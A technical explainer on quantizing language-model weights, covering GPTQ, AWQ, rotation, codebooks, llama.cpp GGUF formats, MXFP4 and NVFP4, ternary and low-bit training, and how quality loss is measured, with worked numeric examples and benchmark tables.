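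Some programs set the scale by dividing the largest absolute weight by 8 instead of 7, which lets them use the sixteenth code, −8. That works well for this group, but a largest weight of +0.50 would need the code 8, which does not exist, so it would be stored as 7 and read back as 0.44. Other programs also store an offset, usually the smallest weight in the group, and count up from it in 15 equal steps. The four weights span 0.81, so dividing by 15 reduces the scale to 0.054.

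### Outliers and small groups

Outliers cause the same problem for weights as for the keys in the KV cache. If the group had a fifth weight of 2.0, the scale would rise to 2.0 ÷ 7, or 0.286. The 2.0 would keep its value, but the smaller weights would lose accuracy. Divided by this scale, 0.12 becomes 0.42 and 0.07 becomes 0.245, and both round to zero. The weight of −0.50 rounds to −2 steps of the scale, or −0.57.

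A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. If they all share one scale, a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for all of them. Giving each group of 32 weights its own scale limits this effect to the 31 other weights in the outlier's group.

Bohn and colleagues tried a single scale and offset for each whole matrix. At 8 bits, Llama-3.1-8B still correctly answered 64% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. At 4 bits it scored 25%, the same as guessing. They raised this to 45%, without dividing the matrices into small groups, by spacing the permitted values more closely near zero, where most weights lie.

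### True bits per weight

How much the scales and offsets add to each code depends on the size of the groups:

bits per weight = bits per code + (bits for the group's scale and offset ÷ group size)

| Format | Scale and offset | Group size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit codes, 16-bit scale and offset | 32 bits | 64 | 4.5 |
| The same with smaller groups (llama.cpp's Q4_1) | 32 bits | 32 | 5 |
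| 4-bit codes, 16-bit scale only (Q4_0) | 16 bits | 32 | 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | 8 bits | 32 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 8 bits | 16 | 4.5 |
| 8-bit codes, 16-bit scale only (Q8_0) | 16 bits | 32 | 8.5 |

Halving the group size from 64 to 32 adds half a bit per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is another 0.5 GB to store and to read for every token, which lowers the maximum speed by a tenth.

### Rounding activations as well

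Activations are the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another, and the device recalculates them for each token. Weight-only quantization rounds only the weights and leaves the activations at 16 bits. Other methods round both so that the chip can multiply low-bit numbers directly.

On a memory-bound device, nearly all of the benefit of rounding comes from rounding the weights. For each generated token, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix uses 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 input activations, so shrinking the activations barely changes how much the device has to read. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) measured the memory traffic of a 7-billion-weight model on an RTX 4090 and found that reading weights outweighed reading activations by orders of magnitude.

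Rounding activations helps where arithmetic is the limit, as in prefill and large batches. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rounded the weights, activations and cache of Llama-2-70B to 4 bits, which made prefill up to 3.33 times as fast with 64 sequences at once. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single layer ran up to 6 times as fast as at 16 bits on an RTX 5090, which has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

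Rounding activations reduces accuracy, and they are harder to round than weights because some are up to 100 times as large as the average. When Egiazarian and colleagues rounded both to 4 bits, weights and activations each caused about half of the lost accuracy. A home user with short prompts who rounded activations as well as weights to 4 bits would therefore roughly double the loss and generate text no faster. Rounding activations to 8 bits is less risky, and some of llama.cpp's code does so briefly within an operation.

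### Unpacking inside the calculation

Most chips cannot multiply a 4-bit number by a 16-bit one, so with weight-only quantization, the software first has to convert each 4-bit weight back into a 16-bit number. The memory saving depends on where it does this conversion.

If a separate program expands the weights and writes them back to working memory, quantization saves storage but not bandwidth, as Sanyal and colleagues put it. For a model with 8 billion weights, the device reads 4 GB of codes, writes 16 GB of expanded weights and then reads those 16 GB back to multiply them. This moves 36 GB per token, compared with 16 GB for the original model.

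Lin and colleagues instead combine the two steps in one program. It reads the packed codes, expands them on the chip, multiplies them and discards the expanded values, so only the 4 GB of codes cross from memory to chip. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of llama.cpp for web browsers that does the same. In decode, each thread needs each weight only once, so it unpacks weights into its own registers, the tiny stores next to the arithmetic units. In prefill, the threads unpack a block of weights into shared on-chip memory and use it for many tokens.

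Unpacking a 4-bit weight takes three operations and using it only one, which explains why unpacking is slow on weak processors. Lin and colleagues reduced this work on ARM processors, the kind used in phones, by storing the weights in an interleaved order. Three instructions then unpack 32 weights together, whereas the usual order needs three per weight. This made their software up to 1.2 times as fast.

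### GPTQ: correcting later weights

Round-to-nearest makes the error in each weight as small as possible, but what matters to the model is the error in each layer's output. GPTQ, by Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), minimises the second of these:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

W is the layer's original weights, Ŵ is its rounded weights, and X is the inputs the layer receives when the model processes sample text, called calibration data. Bohn and colleagues, for example, used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each.

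The method works through one layer at a time:

1. Run the calibration text through the model and record the layer's inputs. From these, calculate the matrix H = 2XXᵀ, which captures how large the inputs are and how strongly they rise and fall together.
2. Round the first column of weights to the nearest permitted values.
3. Adjust all the columns that are still unrounded so that they compensate for the error.
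4. Round the next column, starting from its adjusted values, and repeat until the last.

If rounding turns weight *q* from *w* into *ŵ*, each remaining weight *j* in the same row changes by

−(*w* − *ŵ*) × (H⁻¹)ⱼq ÷ (H⁻¹)qq

If two weights are 0.14 and 0.13 and their inputs are always equal, the correct output is 0.27 times the input. With a scale of 0.1, round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0.1, which gives 0.20 times the input, an error of 0.07. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.1, but then adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.17 and rounds to 0.2. The output is now 0.30 times the input, an error of only 0.03, even though the second weight has moved further from its original value. If the two inputs were uncorrelated, GPTQ would not adjust the second weight.

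*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) contrasts this with methods that score the importance of each weight's error separately and ignore how errors combine. Those methods can prioritize accuracy for the most important weights, but they cannot use one weight's error to cancel another's.

An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, used the same formula but chose a separate order for each row, always picking the weight whose rounding would add the least error. Frantar and colleagues found that the order matters little in large layers. If all rows use the same order, the software updates H⁻¹ once per column instead of once per weight, and rounding a model with 175 billion weights takes about four hours on one data-centre card.

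GPTQ can fit the calibration text too closely. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, using either medical abstracts or business emails for calibration. Calibrating on one kind of text and testing on the other raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ but only by 0.5 to 0.6 with their own method, AWQ.

### AWQ: protecting the weights that meet large activations

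AWQ is based on an experiment with the same 3-bit OPT-6.7B. Lin and colleagues kept 1% of the model's channels at 16 bits and compared three ways of choosing them. A channel is all the weights in a layer that multiply the same input.

| OPT-6.7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits | 10.86 |
| All weights at 3 bits | 23.54 |
| 1% of channels at 16 bits, picked at random | 24.23 |
| 1% at 16 bits, those with the largest weights | 22.37 |
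| 1% at 16 bits, those with the largest activations | 11.39 |

A weight's size was a poor predictor of its importance. Any rounding error in a weight is multiplied by the activation applied to it, so a few channels with large activations caused nearly all of the damage.

Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by a factor before rounding and dividing the matching inputs by the same factor. Without rounding, this would leave the output unchanged. In the group of four weights above, suppose that 0.12 is multiplied by large activations. Doubled to 0.24, it gets the code 3, which stands for 0.214. Halving the input has the same effect as halving this value to 0.107, so the error is 0.013 instead of 0.023. The largest weight in the group is still −0.50, so the scale and the other three codes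 stay the same.

AWQ picks the factors as follows:

1. Run calibration text through the model and record the average size of the activations in each channel.
2. Set each channel's factor to that average raised to the power α.
3. Try 20 values of α between 0 and 1, round the layer with each, and keep the one that brings the layer's output closest to the original.
4. Build the division of the inputs into the preceding operation, so that it usually costs no time when the model runs.

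Factors that are too large make the model worse. Perplexity was 11.92 with a fixed factor of 2 for the important 1%, but it rose to 12.36 with a factor of 4, because in 21% of groups an enlarged weight now set the scale and made the rounding coarser for its neighbours.

AWQ needs only averages from the calibration text, so the choice of text matters less than it does for GPTQ. The two methods can be combined because AWQ changes the weights before rounding and GPTQ changes how they are rounded. On OPT models at 2 bits, the combination had lower perplexity than GPTQ alone.

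### Rotation: spreading the outliers

Multiplying by factors can move an outlier from the activations to the weights, but *DFRot* (2024) points out that this does not remove the outlier. Rotating the weights spreads the outlier over many numbers instead, as rotating the keys does in the KV cache.

The usual choice is a Hadamard rotation, which replaces each number with a combination of all of them, some added and some subtracted, divided by a constant. For four numbers the constant is 2, and applying the rotation twice restores the original numbers. The table shows how the rotation changes three small weights and the outlier of 2.0.

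| Step | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 2.00 |
| Rounded directly to 4 bits | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Rotated | 1.25 | −1.06 | −0.82 | 0.87 |
| Rotated, then rounded to 4 bits | 1.25 | −1.07 | −0.89 | 0.89 |
| Rotated back | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 2.05 |

All three small weights stay nonzero after rounding, and the total squared error falls by 70%, although the outlier now has a small error.

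The purpose of a rotation is to lower the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight, measured as the root mean square. In this example, the ratio falls from 1.97 to 1.23. Ashkboos and colleagues call this ratio incoherence, and a matrix with high incoherence is hard to round.

As with keys and queries, the device can rotate the inputs to match the weights instead of rotating the weights back. If Q is the rotation, (WQ)(Qᵀx) equals Wx. QuaRot multiplies most of the rotations into the weights beforehand, so they add no work when the model runs, and one layer produces activations that are already rotated for the next. The few rotations that remain are Hadamard rotations, which need little more than additions and subtractions. The activations lose their outliers too, which allowed QuaRot to round them to 4 bits.

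QuaRot took the idea of rotation from QuIP and QuIP#, which rotated only the weights. Its rotation is random and does not depend on the model's data. Later methods such as SpinQuant and OSTQuant train the rotation to suit the model.

### Codebooks: rounding several weights together

TaSQ's table of stored patterns for the KV cache is a codebook. Codebook methods for weights, also known as vector quantization, fit the table to the model's weights to minimise the distance between those weights and the patterns that replace them.

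bits per weight = log₂(number of entries) ÷ number of weights per entry

With 256 entries, that is 2 bits per weight if each entry stands for four weights, and 1 bit if it stands for eight.

Ordinary rounding at 2 bits gives each weight four possible values, so a group of four weights has 256 possible combinations. These combinations form a regular grid, and many of them rarely occur in the model. A codebook with 256 entries can place them close to the combinations that do occur. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, codebooks preserved accuracy better than ordinary rounding at the same number of bits, and the advantage grew as the number of bits fell.

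The drawback is that the chip has to look up every entry in the table, and graphics processors handle so many scattered lookups poorly. Wang and colleagues report that some codebook programs run slower than 16-bit ones. They propose a small change to the on-chip memory of AI accelerators. In simulation, it made decoding 1.79 times as fast as at 16 bits, but no chip with this change exists yet.

*HyperQuant* (2026) combines several of these ideas. It rotates the weights and rounds them in small groups to the points of a lattice, a regular arrangement that fills space more efficiently than a square grid. It also gives shorter codes to points that occur more often. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by 3.8%, compared with 6.4% for HIGGS, an earlier method that also uses rotation. At 3 bits, it rose by 22.1%, compared with 33% for HIGGS.

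### The formats in GGUF files

Volunteers developed llama.cpp's own formats in online discussions. Nobody ever fully explained the reasons for their design, according to Levine and colleagues. The formats come in three main families.

The oldest formats, such as Q4_0 and Q8_0, use round-to-nearest with groups of 32 weights.

The k-quants save space by rounding the scales too. Q4_K combines eight groups of 32 weights into a block of 256. Each group has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and two 16-bit numbers for the whole block convert these back to their true size. Modular's *block_Q4_K* documents a layout with 128 bytes for the codes, 12 for the 6-bit scales and offsets, and 4 for the two 16-bit numbers. The total is 144 bytes for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight, compared with 5 if each group of 32 had a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset.

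The i-quants use codebooks, usually with eight weights per entry, in a design that follows QuIP#.

A GGUF file normally mixes quantization types, with more bits for the matrices that rounding harms most. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide, a good mixture greatly reduces the error for a slight increase in size. As a result, a file is larger than its name suggests. The figures below, for Llama-3.1-8B, come from the instructions for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool.

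| Type | Family | Bits per weight | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | oldest | 8.50 | 8.5 GB |
| Q6_K | k-quant | 6.56 | 6.6 GB |
| Q4_K_M | k-quant | 4.89 | 4.9 GB |
| IQ4_XS | i-quant | 4.46 | 4.5 GB |
| Q2_K | k-quant | 3.16 | 3.2 GB |
| IQ2_XXS | i-quant | 2.38 | 2.4 GB |
| IQ1_S | i-quant | 2.00 | 2.0 GB |

The same instructions show that codebook lookups slow generation. The IQ2_XXS file generated 80 tokens per second, while a k-quant file that was a quarter larger, at 3.0 GB, generated 90.

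Whoever makes a GGUF file can supply an importance matrix, which the llama.cpp project highly recommends. The software runs calibration text through the original model and scores each column of weights by how much it affects the output. It then chooses scales that minimise the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its column's score, so columns with high scores end up with smaller errors. Documentation hosted by Mintlify describes the matrix as beneficial for k-quants and required for i-quants. Each column has only one score, so the method, unlike GPTQ, cannot offset one weight's error with another's.

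In 2026, Sanyal and colleagues made these files smaller still by giving common codes shorter bit patterns. They first made the scale up to 1.5 times as large, which concentrates the weights on fewer codes, and used GPTQ to limit the resulting error. For three small models, their files were 5.7 to 31.4% smaller than the smallest llama.cpp file that stayed within the same limit on perplexity.

### MXFP4 and NVFP4

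The codes described so far represent evenly spaced whole numbers. MXFP4 and NVFP4 instead use 4-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. The possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. These values are closer together near zero, where most weights are.

*Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, notes that both formats use identical 4-bit codes. They differ in their scales:

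- MXFP4 has one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, and the scale has to be a power of two. This keeps the hardware simple.
- NVFP4, which NVIDIA developed, has one 8-bit scale for every 16 weights. The scale can take values between the powers of two, and according to *ReSET* (2026), a further 32-bit scale applies to all the groups together.

For the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.07, the ideal scale is about 0.083, which maps −0.50 to −6. NVFP4 can come close to that scale, and 0.31 is then rounded to about 0.33. The nearest scales MXFP4 allows are 0.0625, which is too small to represent −0.50, and 0.125. With 0.125, −0.50 is stored as −4, the values 6 and −6 go unused, and 0.31 is rounded to 0.25.

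Egiazarian and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to these formats. The table shows how much of the model's average score on four tests remained after rounding.

| Format | Round-to-nearest | With rotation | MR-GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 87.8% | 89.3% | 93.3% |
| NVFP4 | 94.7% | 93.8% | 96.1% |
| NVFP4's groups and scales, whole-number codes | 95.2% | 96.0% | 97.1% |

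Rotation helped MXFP4 but slightly hurt NVFP4. An outlier in NVFP4 can affect only the 15 other weights in its group, and the format stores the largest weight in each group almost exactly. Rotation loses that precision for little benefit.

MR-GPTQ is an updated version of GPTQ. It rotates the weights in small blocks, chooses scales that minimise the squared error, and rounds the most important columns first. An older version of GPTQ used the same order but slowed the finished model by 10 to 20%, because the device had to rearrange the columns each time it ran. MR-GPTQ avoids this delay by setting the groups and scales first and restoring the original column order after rounding.

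The last row of the table suggests that NVFP4 is accurate because of its small groups and precise scales, since whole-number codes did at least as well with the same scales. The whole-number version is only an experiment, but NVIDIA's current chips can multiply NVFP4 and MXFP4 numbers directly, which speeds up prefill and large batches.

Other devices can still use these formats by unpacking them in software. Levine and colleagues did this in web browsers with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which comes in MXFP4. For a single user, such a device doesn't get the faster arithmetic, but it reads just as few bytes per token.

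## Training models to work at low precision

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a model whose training didn't account for rounding. GPTQ, AWQ and similar methods reduce the resulting error, but 2 bits allow only four values, and many weights are far from all of them. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding.

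Quantization-aware training reduces only the resources needed to run the finished model. In low-precision training, by contrast, a developer does the arithmetic of training in 8 or even 4 bits to save time and money. In *Ternix*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose weights have only three possible values, but they used 16-bit calculations and kept some of the numbers that control the updates at 32 bits.

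### Passing the gradient through the rounding

In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was. The software then works backwards through the layers to find each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

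Rounding keeps the backward pass from updating the weights. If a weight of 0.18 rounds to 0.1, so does a weight of 0.181. Such a small difference doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the weight never changes.

The usual remedy is to keep two versions of each weight. The model makes its predictions with the rounded version, while training updates a high-precision version called the latent weight. To get a gradient for the latent weight, the software sets the slope of the rounding function to 1, as if the rounding step were absent. This method is called the straight-through estimator (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *pQuant*).

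Suppose the permitted values are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. A latent weight is 0.18, its input is 2, and the correct output is 0.6. One update then goes as follows:

1. The software rounds 0.18 to 0.1, and the output is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.
2. The loss, here the squared error, is (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.16.
3. The gradient for the rounded weight is 2 × (0.2 − 0.6) × 2 = −1.6. The software uses the same number for the latent weight.
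4. With a step size of 0.01, the latent weight rises by 0.016, to 0.196.

The weight still rounds to 0.1, so the model behaves as before. But a second update of the same size brings the latent weight to 0.212, which rounds to 0.3, and the output becomes 0.6. The latent weight accumulates small updates until they are enough to change the rounded weight. After training, the developer needs only the rounded weights.

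When a latent weight is close to a threshold, the rounded weight can also flip back and forth. Small steps rarely change a rounded weight, so Zhang and colleagues begin with large ones, then cut the step size halfway through training so that the weights settle.

A developer can round the weights from the first step of training or start from a model that is already trained. The study *ParetoQ* compared these approaches in models with up to 8 billion weights. According to *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), *ParetoQ* found that training at full precision for about 90% of the training budget and rounding only for the rest gave better results than rounding throughout. Models at 2 bits or fewer also needed more training text before they stopped improving.

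### Apple's 2-bit model

The on-device model that Apple introduced in June 2025 has about 3 billion weights, most of them stored at 2 bits. The embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, is stored at 4 bits and the KV cache at 8. At 2 bits, 3 billion weights take up 0.75 GB, compared with 6 GB at 16 bits.

With only four values, a badly chosen scale does a lot of harm, so Apple had the model learn the scale during training. The starting scale is based on an estimate of where most of the weights lie, so that a few outliers don't stretch it. The four values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the scale, as in the example above, where the scale is 0.2. Apple found that the lopsided set −2, −1, 0 and 1 caused more sudden jumps in the loss. It also turned off weight decay, which routinely pulls all weights towards zero, because this might have bunched the weights in the middle and left the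 outer values unused.

Apple then froze the rounded weights and trained low-rank adapters to recover some of the lost quality. These adapters are small extra matrices in each layer that compensate for the rounding errors. The table shows the results after all these steps. MMLU is the multiple-choice knowledge test from earlier, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Apple model (2025) | Bits per weight | MMLU | IFEval |
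|---|---|---|---|
| On-device | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| On-device | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
| Server | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Server | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

The on-device model lost about three points on each test. The scores include the adapters, so readers can't tell from them how much the adapters recovered.

Apple compressed the server model after training, using a format designed for image textures in video games. Apple's graphics processors have dedicated circuits that unpack this format, so the arithmetic units do not have to. Each block packs 36 weights into 128 bits, or 3.56 bits per weight. Apple also stores a 16-bit number with each block, which brings the total to 4 bits per weight. The server model lost less than a point on MMLU, again with the help of adapters. It is much larger than the on-device model, which may have made it easier to compress, but the result fits a general pattern that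 developers can often do without quantization-aware training at around 4 bits.

### Gemma 4 and gpt-oss

In June 2026, two months after releasing Gemma 4, Google published versions with quantization-aware training. All five sizes are available in Q4_0, the 4-bit llama.cpp format. The two smallest also come in a format for phones. Google estimates that they need this much memory:

| Model | 16 bits | Q4_0 | Mobile | Mobile, text only |
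|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 11.4 GB | 2.9 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.84 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.9 GB | 4.5 GB | 2.5 GB | 2.2 GB |

In the mobile format, Google quantized the parts that generate tokens to 2 bits and kept what it calls the core reasoning layers at higher precision, though its announcement does not specify which layers these are. It also compressed the embeddings and the KV cache. The 0.84 GB figure for E2B excludes the parts that handle images and sound, as well as the per-layer embeddings, which can stay outside fast memory.

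Two other choices suit the format to phone chips. A whole channel of weights shares one scale, whereas Q4_0 has one for every 32 weights. The activation scales are fixed in advance, so the phone does not have to compute them for each token. Both choices make the rounding cruder, but a model trained with them has had a chance to adapt.

Google says that its versions are better than post-training quantization but gives no scores in the announcement. *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, a model card from Prism ML, a company that specialises in very low precision, includes a test of the largest of them. Over 15 benchmarks, the 4-bit Gemma 4 averaged 83.4, compared with 84.6 for the 16-bit original. In the same tests, a conventional 4-bit file of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored 85.0 and its original 85.1. These are different models, and the conventional file actually uses 5.2 bits per weight, but it scored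 so close to its original that quantization-aware training would have had almost no loss to prevent.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, came with most of their weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. OpenAI ran the last stages of training with the weights rounded to this format and published no 16-bit original. The 4-bit version is therefore the standard one, and outsiders cannot measure how much the rounding reduced its quality.

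### Ternary weights

Some developers use fewer than 2 bits per weight. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) presented BitNet b1.58, in which every weight in the large matrices is −1, 0 or +1. The method divides the weights by their average absolute value and rounds each result to the nearest of these three values.

The four weights from the previous section, 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.07, have an average absolute value of 0.25. Dividing by it gives 0.48, −2.00, 1.24 and 0.28, and rounding each result to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1 gives 0, −1, 1 and 0. If the inputs are 3, 1, 4 and 2, the device skips the first and last, subtracts the second and adds the third, which gives 3. Its only multiplication is by the scale of 0.25, which gives 0.75. The original weights would have given 1.24, and errors of this size are why developers train ternary models instead of just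 rounding finished ones.

The "1.58" in the name is the number of bits needed to tell three equally likely values apart. With *n* bits, a computer can distinguish 2ⁿ cases, so three cases need log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. A computer can't store 1.58 bits for a single weight, but it can pack several weights together. Five ternary weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, which fit into the 256 values of one byte, at 1.6 bits per weight. Many programs instead use 2 bits for each weight and leave one of the four codes unused.

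In *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) store some models in less than 1.58 bits per weight by exploiting the fact that the three values are not equally common. In the 29 ternary models they examined, 30 to 51% of the weights were zero. Their format uses one bit to record whether a weight is zero and a second bit for the sign of each nonzero weight. For the model with the most zeros, this takes an average of 1.49 bits per weight, not counting scales.

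### Fewer bytes or fewer multiplications

Ma and colleagues estimated that BitNet b1.58 uses 71 times less energy for the arithmetic in its matrix multiplications. On a memory-bound device, simpler arithmetic increases speed far less than the model's smaller size does. The Intel laptop chip discussed earlier takes about 104 milliseconds to read a 16-bit model with 8 billion weights and 0.26 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Packing ternary weights into 2 bits each would cut the reading time to 13 milliseconds, while eliminating every multiplication could save at most 0.26 milliseconds.

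Measurements mostly support the view that memory limits speed more than arithmetic does. Georganas and colleagues ran the same ternary models with 2-bit packing and with their own smaller format, which reduced the number of bytes but hardly changed the arithmetic. The smaller format was up to 1.18 times as fast on processors with limited memory bandwidth and up to 1.27 times as fast on graphics processors. But on a laptop chip with only eight cores and plenty of bandwidth for each, it was slower with every model because the cores could not unpack the weights quickly enough.

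### Ternary models against ordinary ones of similar size

Ma and colleagues reported in 2024 that BitNet b1.58 matched a 16-bit model of the same size once both had 3 billion weights. They trained both models on 100 billion tokens, which is few by current standards. Zhang and colleagues later trained both designs with 1.3 billion weights on the same number of tokens. Their ternary model averaged one point lower than the 16-bit model on seven tests, close to the 0.8-point gap that Ma and colleagues had found at this size. But its perplexity was worse, at 16.9 compared with 14.4, whereas Ma and colleagues had found almost no difference.

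For someone with a fixed amount of memory, equal numbers of weights are the wrong basis for comparison anyway. A ternary model has to beat an ordinary model that takes up the same space, usually one with fewer weights at 4 bits. Three releases allow a rough comparison:

- BitNet b1.58 2B4T has 2 billion weights. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, describe training it from scratch on 4 trillion tokens.
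- Ternix-9B is Xu and colleagues' ternary version of Qwen3.5-9B. It learned to reproduce the original's probabilities for the next token.
- Ternary Bonsai 27B is Prism ML's version of Qwen3.6-27B, from July 2026.

| Ternary model | Size | Score | Ordinary model | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 0.4 GB | 55.0 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 bits | 0.7 GB | 52.2 |
| Ternix-9B | 2.5 GB | 50.2 | MiniCPM5-2B, 4 bits | 1.6 GB | 48.7 |
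| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 7.2 GB | 80.5 | Qwen3.6-27B, 2.8 bits | 9.4 GB | 72.7 |

The scores are averages over different tests, so they can be compared only within a row. The ternary model has the best score in each row, but none of these comparisons is conclusive.

The sizes in the BitNet row leave out the embeddings, which BitNet does not store as ternary numbers. Xu and colleagues list its complete file at 1.19 GB, almost three times as large. BitNet was well ahead in school maths but five points behind on MMLU.

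Ternix-9B scores only 1.5 points higher than a model that takes up almost 40% less space, and it is worse at writing code. It scores 14.5 points lower than a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-9B, although that copy needs 6.2 GB. However, Ternix-9B was trained on only about 0.66 billion tokens, one six-thousandth as many as BitNet.

Ternary Bonsai has the largest lead, but it is compared with a big model that post-training quantization has compressed to a point where such methods do badly. Prism ML's comparison does not include a smaller model at 4 bits, which a buyer with 7 GB to spare would be more likely to consider. The 12-billion-weight Gemma 4, for example, needs 6.7 GB at 4 bits.

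Apple's model is a further hint that low-bit training can produce a better model for the same memory. Its 2-bit weights take up about as much memory as the 4-bit weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it scored 64.4 on MMLU, while Qwen scored 58.1 in Ma and colleagues' test. However, the test settings differed, and Apple's model is newer.

Larger ternary models exist. DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026) is a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion weights, of which 1 billion are active. It takes up 5.3 GB, and DeepGrove reports that it generates 218 tokens per second on a Mac mini with an M4 chip. The company says it reasons well for its size but may do worse as an agent. The largest ternary model in Georganas and colleagues' survey is a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, but its makers rounded its weights after training.

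### One-bit weights with an 8-bit branch

A weight that can only be −1 or +1 needs a single bit. Zhang and colleagues investigated why models with such weights fall behind. They found that a few weights matter far more than the rest in a 16-bit model, but all weights matter about equally in a 1-bit BitNet model, as if none could take on a special role.

The pQuant method adds a branch with 8-bit weights alongside the 1-bit branch in part of each layer. The 8-bit branch holds about 5% of the model's weights. Training starts with its output multiplied by 2.0 and the 1-bit branch's output multiplied by 0.2, which steers the most important information into the 8-bit branch.

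| 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | Bits per weight | Average of seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| BitNet b1.58 | 2 | 44.4 | 16.9 |
| pQuant | 1.35 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| BitNet, 1-bit | 1 | 42.6 | 21.8 |

The largest pQuant model, with 2.6 billion weights, scored 47.1. It beat the 16-bit model with half as many weights, and its weights took up about a sixth of the memory. Zhang and colleagues did not test a 4-bit copy of the 16-bit model, which would have been harder to beat.

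They also tried eight 8-bit branches, with a router that picks one for each token. This raised the 1.3-billion-weight model to 45.8, slightly above the 16-bit model. Like any mixture-of-experts design, this one takes up more memory but doesn't read more of it per token.

### What low-bit training costs

Rounding even a very large finished model takes only hours on one data-centre card, but Zhang and colleagues needed 8.5 days on 16 such cards to train a pQuant model with 1.3 billion weights. Most of that time goes to training the model from scratch, which would be slow at any precision, but the latent weights also take up extra memory and the repeated rounding adds time. Starting from a finished model takes much less computation, as Ternix shows.

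The training can also fail. Zhang and colleagues report that their 1-bit BitNet models often became unstable, and training had to be restarted from an earlier saved state. Ma and colleagues, however, describe low-bit models as often more stable than ordinary ones. Each weight in their models could take one of three values instead of two, which may explain the difference.

For most users, the bigger drawback is that they depend on the developer. Anyone can round a downloaded model to 4 bits, but quantization-aware training works best with the original training data, which companies rarely publish. Apple's version went through the same training stages as the 16-bit model, with fewer steps. Outsiders have to find substitutes. Xu and colleagues used the original model as a teacher, but their model kept only 77% of the original's score. Google eases this problem by also publishing 16-bit files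 of the weights it trained for rounding, which people can convert to other 4-bit formats.

Chips are the last obstacle, since graphics processors generally have no fast way to multiply ternary weights by 8-bit activations, as Ma and colleagues note. *TernaryLM* (2026) describes a small ternary model that, running on standard multiplication code, used less than half the memory of its 32-bit counterpart but took almost the same time per token (9.41 versus 9.52 milliseconds). Ternary Bonsai could in theory fit into 5.9 GB, but it takes up 7.2 GB because current software stores each weight in 2 bits. Prism ML directs users to its own version of llama.cpp.

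Good software can make up for much of this. Ternix uses lookup tables to avoid multiplying by weights. Three ternary weights have 27 possible combinations, so for every three inputs the program calculates all 27 sums once, then looks up the right one for each row of the matrix. On a laptop with an Intel Core Ultra 5, Ternix-9B generated 32 tokens per second with the tables and 9 without them. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-9B generated 10 on the same laptop.

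## What abilities are lost at each bit width

People who publish quantized models often describe them as nearly as good as the original, which can be true by some measures but not others.

### Measures of quality loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. At each position, the software records the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If every probability is one quarter, perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

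Divergence compares the copy's probabilities with the original's for every possible next token. Suppose the original gives "tea" 70% and "coffee" 30%, while the copy gives them 60% and 40%. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.10 here. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the more common measure, multiplies each of the original's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the copy's and adds the results: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.022.

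Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. The flip rate is the share of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed it because accuracy can stay level while many answers change. For example, suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
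|---|---|---|
| Original right | 64 | 6 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 24 |

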